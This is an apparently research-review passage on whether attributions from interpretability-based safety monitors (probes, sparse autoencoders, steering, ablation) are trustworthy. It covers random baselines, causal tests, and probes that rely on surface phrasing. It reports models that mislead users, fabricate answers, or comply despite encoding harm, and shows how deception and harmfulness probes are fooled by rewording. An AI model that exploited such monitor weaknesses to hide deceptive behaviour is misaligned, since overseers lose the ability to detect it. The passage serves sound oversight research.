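In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis linked parts of its brain to the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of neural networks have similar problems.

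Its main example is a version of BERT with random weights. A simple probe on this network's activations predicted the sentiment of sentences from movie reviews with better than chance accuracy. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, but even random weights turn different words into different activations, so a probe can learn that the activations produced by "excellent" usually come with a positive label. The sentiment information comes from the text, and the random network's activations preserve some of it.

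The paper therefore proposes comparing a probe with probes on randomized networks as well as with guessing. An auditor creates B networks with the same architecture and random weights, trains a probe on each, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

For example, if two of 20 random networks match the trained one, p is 3/21, or 0.14. The smallest possible p with 20 networks is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 are enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

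*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied the test to three tasks, with 100 random networks for each:

| Task | Trained network compared with random ones |
|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | No layer is significantly better |
| Part of speech, BERT | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Coordinates of places, Pythia-160M | The final layers are clearly better |

The probe predicted sentiment much better than guessing from every layer of the trained BERT, but that accuracy alone doesn't show that the trained network computes sentiment. BERT could still have learned something about sentiment, since a test on 1,000 sentences can miss a modest difference, and its advantage over random networks grew in the later layers.

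For the place coordinates, the random networks kept the trained word embeddings and randomized only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and trained layers did slightly better than random ones. Most of the geographical information was therefore already in the embeddings.

The same probably applies to many safety probes, because harmful and harmless training examples often use different words. A probe that does no better than a probe trained on a random network could still be a useful monitor, and its exact contributions would still explain its score. But its success wouldn't justify telling an overseer that the monitored model "represents harmful intent".

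The paper also lists comparisons for different questions, such as randomizing only some layers, using a partly trained model, or randomly rotating the activations. Rotation replaces the original coordinates with arbitrary ones, but a linear probe with an L2 penalty gives the same scores once the auditor refits the probe. Rotation is therefore a good test of claims about individual coordinates.

Jiao and Anderson found that 23 of 2,560 coordinates made up half of the difference between unsafe and safe tool use. Positive and negative contributions partly cancel in the total, so a few large ones can reach half of it by chance. If the probe's weights had a cosine of 0.1 with the average difference between the pairs, about 30 coordinates would be enough after a random rotation. Unless rotated coordinates give a number much higher than 23, the result doesn't suggest that the original ones are special.

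### Readable features from random language models

SAEs can also produce readable results from random networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several randomized versions. As a control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of its token embeddings, so the same token had a different embedding each time.

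A language model wrote descriptions of 100 features sampled from each SAE. The same model then used each description to judge whether marked tokens activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. For the smallest models, the trained versions scored higher.

These descriptions can be correct. A random network still gives the token "password" its own pattern of activations, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to that token, and "password" is an accurate name for that feature. A high score shows that the name describes when the feature is active, not that the language model learned a concept.

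Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct tokens activated each feature. In random models, features mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas in trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. An auditor could use this measure to check a feature named "deception". If the feature responds almost entirely to the word "deceive", it may only be detecting the word.

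### Random features in a trained language model

It is also possible to keep the trained language model and randomize parts of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested three versions:

- Frozen decoder: the features' directions keep their random starting values, but the encoder learns when each feature is active.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
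- Frozen encoder: random weights determine what activates each feature, and training adjusts only the threshold and the decoder.

They summarize the interpretability results as 0.87 for these baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and the sparse probing results as 0.69 and 0.72. Chance is 0.5 for both measures. The interpretability score is the accuracy with which a language model predicts from a feature's description whether a passage activates it. Sparse probing measures how well a single feature can classify texts by properties such as language, profession or sentiment.

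The two differences are small enough that noise matters. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated such benchmarks on an unchanged SAE and found that scores from single runs must differ by at least 0.016 for interpretability and 0.035 for one-feature probing to be reliably different. The interpretability gap is therefore probably real, while a probing gap of 0.03 in a single run could be noise. However, Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs three times, and the fully trained ones did significantly better on one-feature probing in 21 of 30 comparisons.

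The baselines are also less random than the summary suggests. High interpretability came from the soft-frozen decoder, whose encoder could learn freely. A decoder direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one. By comparison, two random directions in the study's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the restriction leaves a lot of room for learning. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7 in one type of SAE.

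A feature's name depends only on its encoder, but its contribution to a monitoring probe's score also depends on its decoder direction. When the decoder is frozen, a feature has a trained encoder and a random direction. It could be accurately named "passwords" and still raise or lower the score almost arbitrarily, and tests of names would not detect this problem.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee meaningful features either. On artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The SAEs mainly found the most common features.

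### Where trained features clearly win

A later comparison is more favorable to SAEs. In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) used SAE features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict the outcomes of clinical trials. To see whether the features matched human concepts, he used descriptions of 1,000 trials in which experts had marked 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or alcohol abuse. For each attribute, he chose the feature that detected it best in half of the trials and tested that feature on the other half.

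He compared the SAE with a random dictionary, which projects an activation onto 65,536 random directions and involves no training. He also tested "dense neurons", his term for the activation's own coordinates with negative values set to zero. These differ from the MLP neurons that Cammarata studied.

| | SAE | Random dictionary | Dense neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 65,536 | 65,536 | 4,096 |
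| Attributes detected with F1 above 0.5 | 58 | 19 | 5 |
| Attributes detected with F1 above 0.7 | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| Probe accuracy for trial completion | 64.8% | 62.9% | 56.9% |

The SAE and the random dictionary have the same number of features, so the SAE's advantage can't come from having more of them. The dense neurons, however, had fewer chances to match an attribute. Probe accuracy is nearly the same for the SAE and the random dictionary, because a probe can combine many features that mean little individually.

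Shen also tested names for the features that each probe selected. A second language model could identify the activating passages from the name for 46% of the SAE features, 20% of the random directions and 25% of the neurons. When the passages included weak activations, the figures fell to 25%, 4% and 7%. The comparison seems biased toward the SAE, because its probe apparently chose only from features that had already passed a naming test, but more than half of its names still failed when he tested them again.

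The three studies appear to disagree partly because they randomized different things:

| Study | Language model | Features | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heap and colleagues | Random | Trained SAE | Whether readable names require a trained language model |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Trained | Partly frozen SAE | Whether high benchmark scores require a fully trained SAE |
| Shen | Trained | Random dictionary | Whether training the SAE helps single features match specific concepts |

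Korznikov and colleagues' frozen encoder and Shen's random dictionary are the most comparable, since random weights determine when the features are active in both. Both produced far fewer features with reliable names than a trained SAE. The measures also differ in difficulty, because one of tens of thousands of random features may separate broad categories such as languages fairly well by chance, but detecting a specific medical attribute with few false alarms is harder.

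Shen's result is good evidence that SAE training finds features closer to human concepts than random directions are. It comes from one SAE on one layer of one model. None of the comparisons used a random language model, so the result doesn't show that Llama learned the medical concepts instead of just preserving information from the words.

### A sequence of checks for a monitor

These tests are cheap compared with training a language model, so a monitoring team could run them before showing attributions to overseers:

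1. Replace the monitor's weights with random ones and recompute the attributions for the same flags. Compare them with signs, without signs, and in the form that overseers will see. If the display barely changes, don't use it.
2. Refit the monitor on shuffled labels and repeat the comparison. Mix the two sets of explanations and ask reviewers which ones come from the real monitor. If they can't tell, they shouldn't rely on how sensible an explanation looks.
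3. Include long conversations in which only a short passage should matter, so that a correct explanation has to change.
4. For a probe, give random labels to recurring templates, topics or data sources, and measure how well the probe learns them. High accuracy means that the probe could be relying on them for the real labels too.
5. Train the same probe on at least 20 randomized versions of the monitored model. If it does about as well on them, describe the attribution as an explanation of the monitor's score, and make no claim about what the monitored model has learned.
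6. If the explanation singles out coordinates, repeat the analysis after a random rotation. If it uses named features, compare them with a random dictionary and test each name on new passages, including ones that activate the feature only weakly.

An attribution that passes all six checks could still describe features that the monitored model never uses. To rule that out, the team would have to change those features inside the model and see whether its behavior changes.

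## Whether the cited features drive the monitored model's behavior

A probe can detect information that the monitored model never uses. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, h = (q, q), where q is the strength of some sign of deception, and the model's later layers use only the first coordinate. A probe with weights (0.5, 0.5) gives the score q, and its exact attribution assigns half the credit to each coordinate. No calculation on the probe alone can show that only the first coordinate affects the model's behavior.

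Real models also contain information that their answers don't reflect. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares a probe's output with the model's yes-or-no answer from the same run, and reports that models can encode which of two events causes the other without expressing it in their answers. To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to change its activations and see what it does next.

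### Removing and adding information

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a test that removes the information a probe detects and measures how the model's behavior changes. A later refinement, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), breaks the test into four questions:

1. Does the model contain the information?
2. Does the model do worse at its task after researchers remove the information?
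3. Is the loss larger than after removing the same amount of random information?
4. Does adding the information back restore most of the performance?

*Amnesic Probing* applied the test to linguistic properties. How accurately a probe detected a property was almost unrelated to how much the model's word predictions depended on that property (the rank correlation was about 0.09, indistinguishable from zero).

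Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations to test whether the direction is enough to change behavior, while ablation removes the direction to test whether the behavior needs it. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction reliably changed the language in which models wrote, but removing it didn't completely erase the choice of language, probably because other parts of the activation also encode that choice.

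The best place to detect a property can also differ from the best place to change it. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct reasons to mislead users without telling it to do so. Probes on the response tokens distinguished deceptive responses from honest ones with 93% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, while probes on the last token of the prompt reached 53%, close to chance. Yet directions computed at that last prompt token worked best for steering. Subtracting one of them turned 86% of fabricated answers honest. Random directions did the same for 35%, so much of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any direction. The model rarely fabricated answers without steering, so these percentages come from few scenarios.

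Steering can also fail for reasons unrelated to the feature. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe recovered the truth perfectly, but steering with small amounts of its direction had no consistent effect on the model's answers. The model had given no truthful answers in those trials before steering, so the test could only have detected an increase in truthful answers. *Position* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence in misalignment research, argues that failed steering weakens claims about how a model works but doesn't refute a feature's usefulness for detection.

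Strong steering can reduce dishonesty without making an agent more honest. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) steered an agent away from dishonest behavior whenever a detector predicted it. Raising the steering strength from 2.0 to 2.5 reduced dishonesty further, but it also reduced honesty because more runs ended in invalid outcomes. An auditor who counted only dishonest runs would have preferred the higher setting.

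### True and false answers in Gemma-2-9B

Tiwari and colleagues used ablation to check the individual SAE features behind a probe. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". The probe was a direction in layer 20 that detected whether a statement was true with an AUROC of 0.98, meaning a random true statement scored higher than a random false one 98% of the time.

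They ranked the SAE's 16,384 features by alignment with the probe, |w·d_i|, and separately by the slope of the model's margin (the logit for "True" minus the logit for "False") as each feature's strength changes. The two rankings shared 2 of their top 16 features, 12 of their top 100, and 22 of their top 200. An overlap of about 12% is far more than chance would produce, but most of the top features in the probe ranking are still missing from the top of the margin ranking.

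Tiwari and colleagues then subtracted sets of features from the activation and let the model finish its answer. "Shared" features were near the top of both the probe's and the model's rankings, and "probe-only" features were near the top of only the probe's.

| Features removed | Answers changed, main test | Average of five repeats | Held-out statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 13% to 27% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
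| Probe-only | 6% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The 13% came from removing 16 shared features and the 27% from removing 54. Every output was still "True" or "False", so the changes weren't caused by the model breaking down.

In the held-out test, the probe and both rankings were computed on half of the statements, and features were removed on the other half. The feature groups stayed in the same order, but the gap between shared and probe-only features shrank to less than four percentage points. Removing probe-only features still changed answers about eight times as often as removing random ones, so the model uses them more than the label "probe-only" suggests.

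The random features are a weak control, though, because most SAE features are inactive on any given prompt, so removing 16 random ones hardly changes the activation. The 16 features most aligned with the probe are a more convincing control. Removing them took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared features, but changed only half as many answers. The size of the disturbance therefore can't explain why removing the shared features changed more answers.

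Removing 16 shared features lowered the model's accuracy on 800 statements from 40% to 33%. It changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Part of this imbalance arises because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, which left few "False" answers to change. But the rates also differ, with 12% of the "True" answers changing and 4% of the "False" ones. The features clearly affect the answer, but they seem to control a general preference for "True" more than deception. An overseer who saw them labeled "deception features" would wrongly expect their removal to make the model honest.

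The 12% overlap also makes attributions look worse than they are, because it is based on alignment and not on contributions to the score. When Tiwari and colleagues chose features with their trained mask, which takes strength into account, the results were quite different:

| Removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 features from the mask | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% | 0.05 |
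| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 features with the steepest slopes | 5.4% | 0.06 |

The features the mask selected changed the most answers, although the selection used no information about the model's output. Removing the entire probe direction changed 18.1% of answers, hardly more than those 16 features did. In this experiment, the features that contributed most to the probe's score were also a good guide to the model's behavior. The features with the steepest slopes changed the fewest answers of the four sets, so the ranking that was supposed to represent the model was not very reliable either.

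Still, removing a direction that detects truth almost perfectly left more than four fifths of the answers unchanged. The experiment also covers only one layer of one model, with one-word answers.

### Tracing a probe's score through the model

Ablating features in the probe's own layer doesn't show how the information got there. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, extended a method called the attribution graph, which traces a number back through a model's earlier layers. Their version, concept-targeted attribution, works as follows:

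1. Replace the model's MLP layers with a transcoder. Like an SAE, a transcoder has many features of which few are active at once, but it reproduces what the MLP layers add to the activations.
2. Run one prompt and hold the attention weights and other nonlinear parts fixed at their values for that prompt. Each feature's effect on later features is then linear.
3. Choose a target number and calculate how much each feature contributes to it, either directly or through later features.
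4. Keep the features that together account for 80% of the effect.

Earlier attribution graphs used the logit of the next token as the target, whereas concept-targeted attribution uses the probe's score. Suppose a harassment report quotes a toxic message, and the model continues with "removed". A graph for "removed" explains why the model chose that word, while a graph for a toxicity probe explains how the quotation's toxicity became detectable in the activations.

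Palit and colleagues built both graphs for 50 prompts per concept in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. They then removed the features that appeared in only one graph or in both. The table gives the average probe score and how often the most likely next token changed.

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Token changed | Truthfulness score | Token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
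| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the output's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, removing the probe-only features cut the score by 60% but never changed the next token. Removing the output-only features always changed the token but barely changed the score. The same pattern appeared for toxicity in a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. The result was less clear for truthfulness in Gemma, where removing the probe-only features changed a quarter of the tokens.

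The separation results partly from how Palit and colleagues chose the sets. They put all the features that mattered to both targets in a third group, which made it likely that each remaining group would affect only its own target. In the toxicity test, the third group was nearly as large as the probe-only group (about 166 features compared with 190), and removing it lowered the score slightly more than removing the probe-only group did. The toxicity probe therefore depends heavily on features that the output also depends on. Palit and colleagues don't report what happens when the same number of active features are removed at random. That comparison would show how much of the 100% comes from deleting some 350 features at once.

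The next token is also a narrow measure of behavior. A toxic passage might leave the next word unchanged but still determine whether the model refuses a request a few sentences later. The 0% result shows only that removing the features didn't change the most likely next word.

Even so, an overseer could learn things from such a graph that a list of features in one layer wouldn't show. Much of the toxicity score came from two features in the model's first layer, one for insults about people's intelligence and another for expletives and slurs. Each was present in about half the prompts. But the graph describes a model with a transcoder in place of its MLP layers, so it can miss anything that the transcoder merges or leaves out.

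### Shapley values compared with measured effects

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether attributions to SAE features predict what happens when those features change. They used GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million parameters, and two probes that classify movie reviews as positive or negative. One probe was linear, and the other was a small neural network with 116 input features.

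For the neural network, Shapley values, integrated gradients and gradient times input ranked the features similarly, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed then increased each feature's strength inside GPT-2 and measured how much the model's logit for "wonderful" rose or fell relative to its logit for "awful". The sizes of the attributions correlated with the sizes of these effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. For the direction of the effects, the correlations were slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero.

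The attributions explain the probe's score, while the measured effects concern GPT-2's output, so a mismatch between them doesn't show that Shapley values misdescribe the probe. For the linear probe, the Shapley values are exact, and they matched GPT-2's behavior about equally poorly. The comparison mainly measures how much the features that drive the probe's score differ from those that drive GPT-2's output. It is also somewhat noisy, because the difference between two logits is a rough measure of sentiment.

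Averaging the contributions also contributed to the poor results for direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed contributions over 2,000 reviews, with 100 other reviews as the baseline. For the linear probe, this average is the feature's weight times the difference between its mean strengths in the two samples. Both samples contain the same kind of text, so the means differ only by sampling error, and the sign of the difference is close to random. The probe's plain weights, which don't have this problem, predicted the direction of the effects with a correlation of 0.41.

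The results for single sentences are more relevant to an overseer explaining one flag, because the effects are not averaged across sentences. Among the features active in a sentence, the size of a feature's Shapley value correlated only weakly with the effect of removing the feature, at 0.20 for the linear probe and 0.08 for the neural network. The correlations for direction were also weak, at 0.14 and 0.09.

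In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited the sentences themselves, so they knew what had changed the sentiment. They either appended a phrase such as "it was wonderful" or deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. They then checked whether attributions ranked the features that had changed above randomly chosen ones. The AUROC was 0.792 for insertions but 0.520, close to chance, for deletions. They suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly.

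Word position may also matter. The attributions describe the activation at the last token, and an inserted word was always next to that token, whereas a deleted word could have been anywhere in the sentence. If the asymmetry holds for safety monitors, attributions would be better at revealing a suspicious phrase than the absence of a reassuring one, such as a missing request for the user's consent.

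### Real causes that ablation misses

A feature can drive behavior even if removing it changes nothing, because a second feature may be enough to produce the same answer, as when a user states a malware request twice.

Models can also compensate for what researchers remove. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that after researchers disabled one attention layer, another had a larger effect on the output. Late MLP layers, which often lower the probability of the most likely token, also lowered it less. The paper discusses whether the component responsible for the output is the one that has the effect in the intact model or the one that takes over.

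Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this compensation is already present before the ablation. They studied true and false statements in four models, including the one that Tiwari and colleagues used. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the answer. Other neurons, which they call counterweights, push against the answer in proportion to the core's signal, so they push less when that signal shrinks.

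For example, suppose a core neuron adds 10 to the margin for the correct answer, and a counterweight that responds to it subtracts 4. Removing the core neuron also removes that response, so the margin falls by only 6, and an auditor would underestimate the neuron's direct contribution of 10. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later neurons and directions and found that 52 were counterweights, while another 16 passed the core's signal on. They had selected all 81 because their output weights involved words for truth or falsity, so the proportions may not hold for the rest of the model.

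They also show that setting an activation to zero doesn't remove a fixed amount of information. Let a be a neuron's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on a matching statement with the opposite truth value. With m as the average of the two, setting the activation to v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value for the opposite statement. Three invented cases show what happens when v is zero:

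| Activation on the statement | Activation on its opposite | Dose at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 5 | 4 | −9 |

Setting the neuron to zero removes exactly the signal only in the first case. In the third, the neuron barely distinguishes the two statements, but setting it to zero moves it far past its value for either. This problem is less common with SAE features because most of them are zero on most inputs, but it remains for a feature that is active on both true and false statements.

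The measured effect also depends on how many features are removed. When Tiwari and colleagues removed increasing numbers of shared features, the proportion of changed answers rose to 31% with 96 features removed, then fell to 10% with all 126 removed. The last 30 features pushed the answer in the opposite direction, so removing them partly cancelled the effect of removing the others. An auditor who tested only the full set would have concluded that these features matter much less than they do.

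### Activations the model never produces

Ablation can also exaggerate a feature's role by creating activations that no real input produces, much as shuffling correlated features creates unrealistic inputs. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that several common interventions shift activations away from natural ones, and that replacing activations with SAE reconstructions does too.

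A shift is harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. In the worst case, it activates a pathway that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs, and that pathway produces the answer the researchers expected. The researchers would then wrongly take the result as confirmation of how the model normally works.

To measure how well researchers could detect this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so only an intervention could activate them. Two common measures of how far a changed activation lies from natural ones did poorly at detecting interventions that worked through a planted pathway. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", their AUROCs were between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing. These interventions tended to stay closer to natural activations than those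 that worked properly.

Liu and Chen's own check forces each neuron in later layers to stay within its range in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The check identified the misleading interventions with AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual, neither the check nor its refinements worked reliably.

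In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. But in one grammar test on Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did. That test searched for a direction that produces the desired answer, and Liu and Chen had excluded the directions the model normally uses. The danger therefore seems greatest when researchers optimize an intervention until it works. Tiwari and colleagues trained their mask to reproduce the probe's score, not to change the model's answers, so they didn't do this. But their other checks, such as whether the model still answered "True" or "False", wouldn't reveal an unusual pathway that leads to a normal-looking answer.

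### Explaining the monitor and changing the model

A feature that only the probe uses still correctly explains why the monitor fired. In the example at the start of this section, the monitored model doesn't use the second coordinate, but that coordinate provides half of the probe's score, so an attribution that left it out would be unfaithful to the probe.

A monitor may be most useful when the monitored model doesn't act on what the probe detects. If the model's activations encode that a request is harmful but the model complies anyway, the overseer needs to know. Requiring every cited feature to drive the model's behavior would rule out such warnings.

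The distinction matters when someone uses an attribution to decide what to change in the model. A developer who suppressed the toxicity features at the top of a probe's attribution could get the result Palit and colleagues measured, in which the score fell by 60% but the next token never changed. The monitor would raise fewer flags, and the model might behave just as before. The developer should judge the change by the model's behavior, not by the probe's score. An unchanged score doesn't show that behavior is unchanged either, because removing the output-only features changed every next token but barely changed the toxicity score.

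## Whether attributions reveal a monitor that relies on surface cues

A monitor can score very well on its test data because it has learned a surface cue, meaning wording, format or topic that accompanies risky behavior but isn't the risk. Several safety probes make errors that suggest they rely on such cues. Attributions should help, since a developer who saw the cue highlighted could repair the monitor. In experiments with planted cues, attributions reveal the cue fairly well when the developer already suspects it, but much less reliably when nobody does.

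### Probes that respond to phrasing

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, using the last token's activation in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same sources, but some failed almost completely on harmful prompts from other collections. One probe on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 caught 0.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a collection of harmful prompts, although it classified 94.6% of unfamiliar harmless prompts correctly.

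To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, such as changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes labeled only 8% to 37% of these rewrites harmless. After GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites to change their sentence structure, the probes labeled 83% to 100% of them harmless.

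The first result is strong evidence that the probes responded to phrasing. The recovery after paraphrasing is weaker evidence than it looks, because similar probes had also mislabeled most harmful prompts from unfamiliar collections as harmless. They may label prompts with almost any unfamiliar phrasing as harmless. An auditor who repeats the test should therefore paraphrase the harmful originals too.

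Alarming words also caused errors. In the XSTest test set, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts that contain dangerous-sounding words, for example "How to kill a Python process".

Words alone were enough to do well on the original data. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate. Wang and colleagues also asked the language models directly whether prompts were harmful, and the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that understanding. But the questions were about the original prompts, so these figures don't show that the models would have judged the harmless rewrites correctly.

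The training data probably caused much of the problem. The harmful prompts came from one collection and the harmless ones from another, so any difference in style between the collections could separate the classes as well as harmfulness could.

### Deception probes and open falsehoods

*Position* describes a stress test of two deception probes that Apollo Research built for Llama-3.3-70B. One was trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, the other on role-playing scenarios. In the test, the model often said false things but never tried to deceive anyone.

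| What the model did | Instruction probe, false positives | Role-play probe, false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Was sarcastic, played "wrong answers only", or recited a liar's line as an actor | 87% to 100% | 87% to 100% |
| Answered as a medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |
| Answered as an alien, or paraphrased or translated a lie | Below 36% | Below 36% |

No single cue explains this pattern. If the probes simply detected false statements, they should have flagged paraphrased lies about as often as recited ones. That comparison is imperfect, though, because the paraphrase in the published example comes with an introduction and a closing comment, and the test averaged the probes' scores over all tokens. The low rate for the alien may mean little, because the alien in the published example correctly names Russia as the largest country on Earth. The paper limits its conclusion to these two probes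 and these conditions, and recommends adding negative controls, harmless examples that share the surface cues of the harmful ones.

### A probe that generalizes better

The high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues are the best evidence against reliance on surface cues. They were trained on synthetic conversations, yet their mean AUROC was above 0.91 on six quite different datasets, including medical transcripts, records of tool use and attacks in several languages.

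McKenzie and colleagues also used better training data. GPT-4o wrote both the high-stakes and the low-stakes examples, so a monitor couldn't infer the label from differences between sources. The researchers then removed examples that a classifier could label from single words such as "minor" or "trivial".

Some cues remained after this filtering. The best probe flagged a question from someone who had collected a food delivery through the emergency exit, but not once the word "emergency" was removed. Other cues, such as jokes and the phrase "minor wound", sometimes lowered the score in situations that really were high-stakes.

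A probe can make such errors and still have a high AUROC on unfamiliar data. If "emergency" accompanies high stakes in both the synthetic conversations and the medical transcripts, a probe that relies on the word will do well on both. The test sets may also have been too easy to reveal this reliance. GPT-4o labeled both the training data and the test sets, and McKenzie and colleagues excluded conversations whose stakes were ambiguous, where a cue probably misleads most often.

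McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report in a blog post about the same work that adding 32 labeled examples from the target data, which represents the intended use, raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that adding 256 raised it above 0.97.

### Tests with planted cues

In all these cases, researchers found the cue by editing or choosing prompts. To test whether an attribution would have revealed it, they need a classifier whose cue they already know. They can plant a cue in the training data, confirm that the classifier relies on it, and check whether the attribution highlights it. Three studies from 2021 and 2022 developed this approach using models far smaller than current language models.

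Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added training examples in which invented tokens such as "#0" and "#1" determined the label. The resulting classifiers were almost 100% accurate on texts where only these tokens predicted the label, while classifiers trained without the added examples scored 50%. For a BERT classifier of toxic comments, the table shows how many of the invented tokens each attribution method ranked at the very top.

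| Method | One token | Token that counts only if another is present | Two tokens whose order matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| LIME, best setting | 100% | 59% | 78% |
| Integrated gradients, mask as baseline | 69% | 50% | 47% |
| Gradient times input | 41% | 43% | 47% |

The most successful method measures how sensitive the score is to each token but ignores direction, so it can find a cue but can't show whether the cue counted for or against a flag. It also wasn't the best for every model. In an older recurrent network, it found only about half of the cue tokens when the cue had two parts, while gradient times input found every cue that was a single token.

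In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones, so that only the articles predicted the label. The classifier was more than 97% accurate, so it must have used them. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of its attention weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Because the classifier used a recurrent network, attention to other words could still have picked up information from the articles. Even so, a reviewer looking at the highlighted text would have missed the cue.

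Zhou and colleagues also tested models that first select a few words and then classify the text from those words alone. These models found the articles easily, but when half of each review contained articles unrelated to the label, they selected some of those too. On images, attribution methods detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Similarly, Xie and Al-Moubayed's attributions revealed inserted words better than deleted ones.

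Attributions can also highlight a cue that the model doesn't rely on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained some image classifiers to rely on a small text tag and others to ignore it. They then compared attribution maps for tagged images with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. For integrated gradients on hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.67 when the classifier relied on the tag and 0.46 when it didn't. On photographs of dogs, it was 0.79 and 0.77, so the maps barely helped to tell the classifiers apart.

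Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before using it to explain the real model, by training a model that must use a known cue and checking that the method highlights that cue. For a safety monitor, a developer could plant a phrase in the harmful training examples, retrain the monitor and check whether its attributions highlight the phrase. If they don't, the developer has good reason to choose another method. Even if they do, the test is evidence only about cues similar to the planted phrase.

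### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a cue

A developer who suspects that a monitor relies on a particular cue can choose inputs that contain it and check whether the attributions highlight it. Without that suspicion, the developer may never examine such an input, or may see the cue highlighted and not consider it important.

Adebayo and colleagues tested this difference by asking 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. When the classifier relied on a planted cue, people who saw no explanation gave a median rating of 4. Those who saw attributions gave a median of 3, whether or not they had heard about possible cues. The attributions thus made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject a faulty classifier. The median fell to 2 only among people who knew about possible cues and saw a different kind of explanation, which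 measured the influence of named concepts.

Some cues, such as a blurred background, have no visible location. All the attribution methods struggled to reveal a classifier's reliance on this blur, even when the researchers knew about it. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation when the cue is unknown, and argues that some types may be effective.

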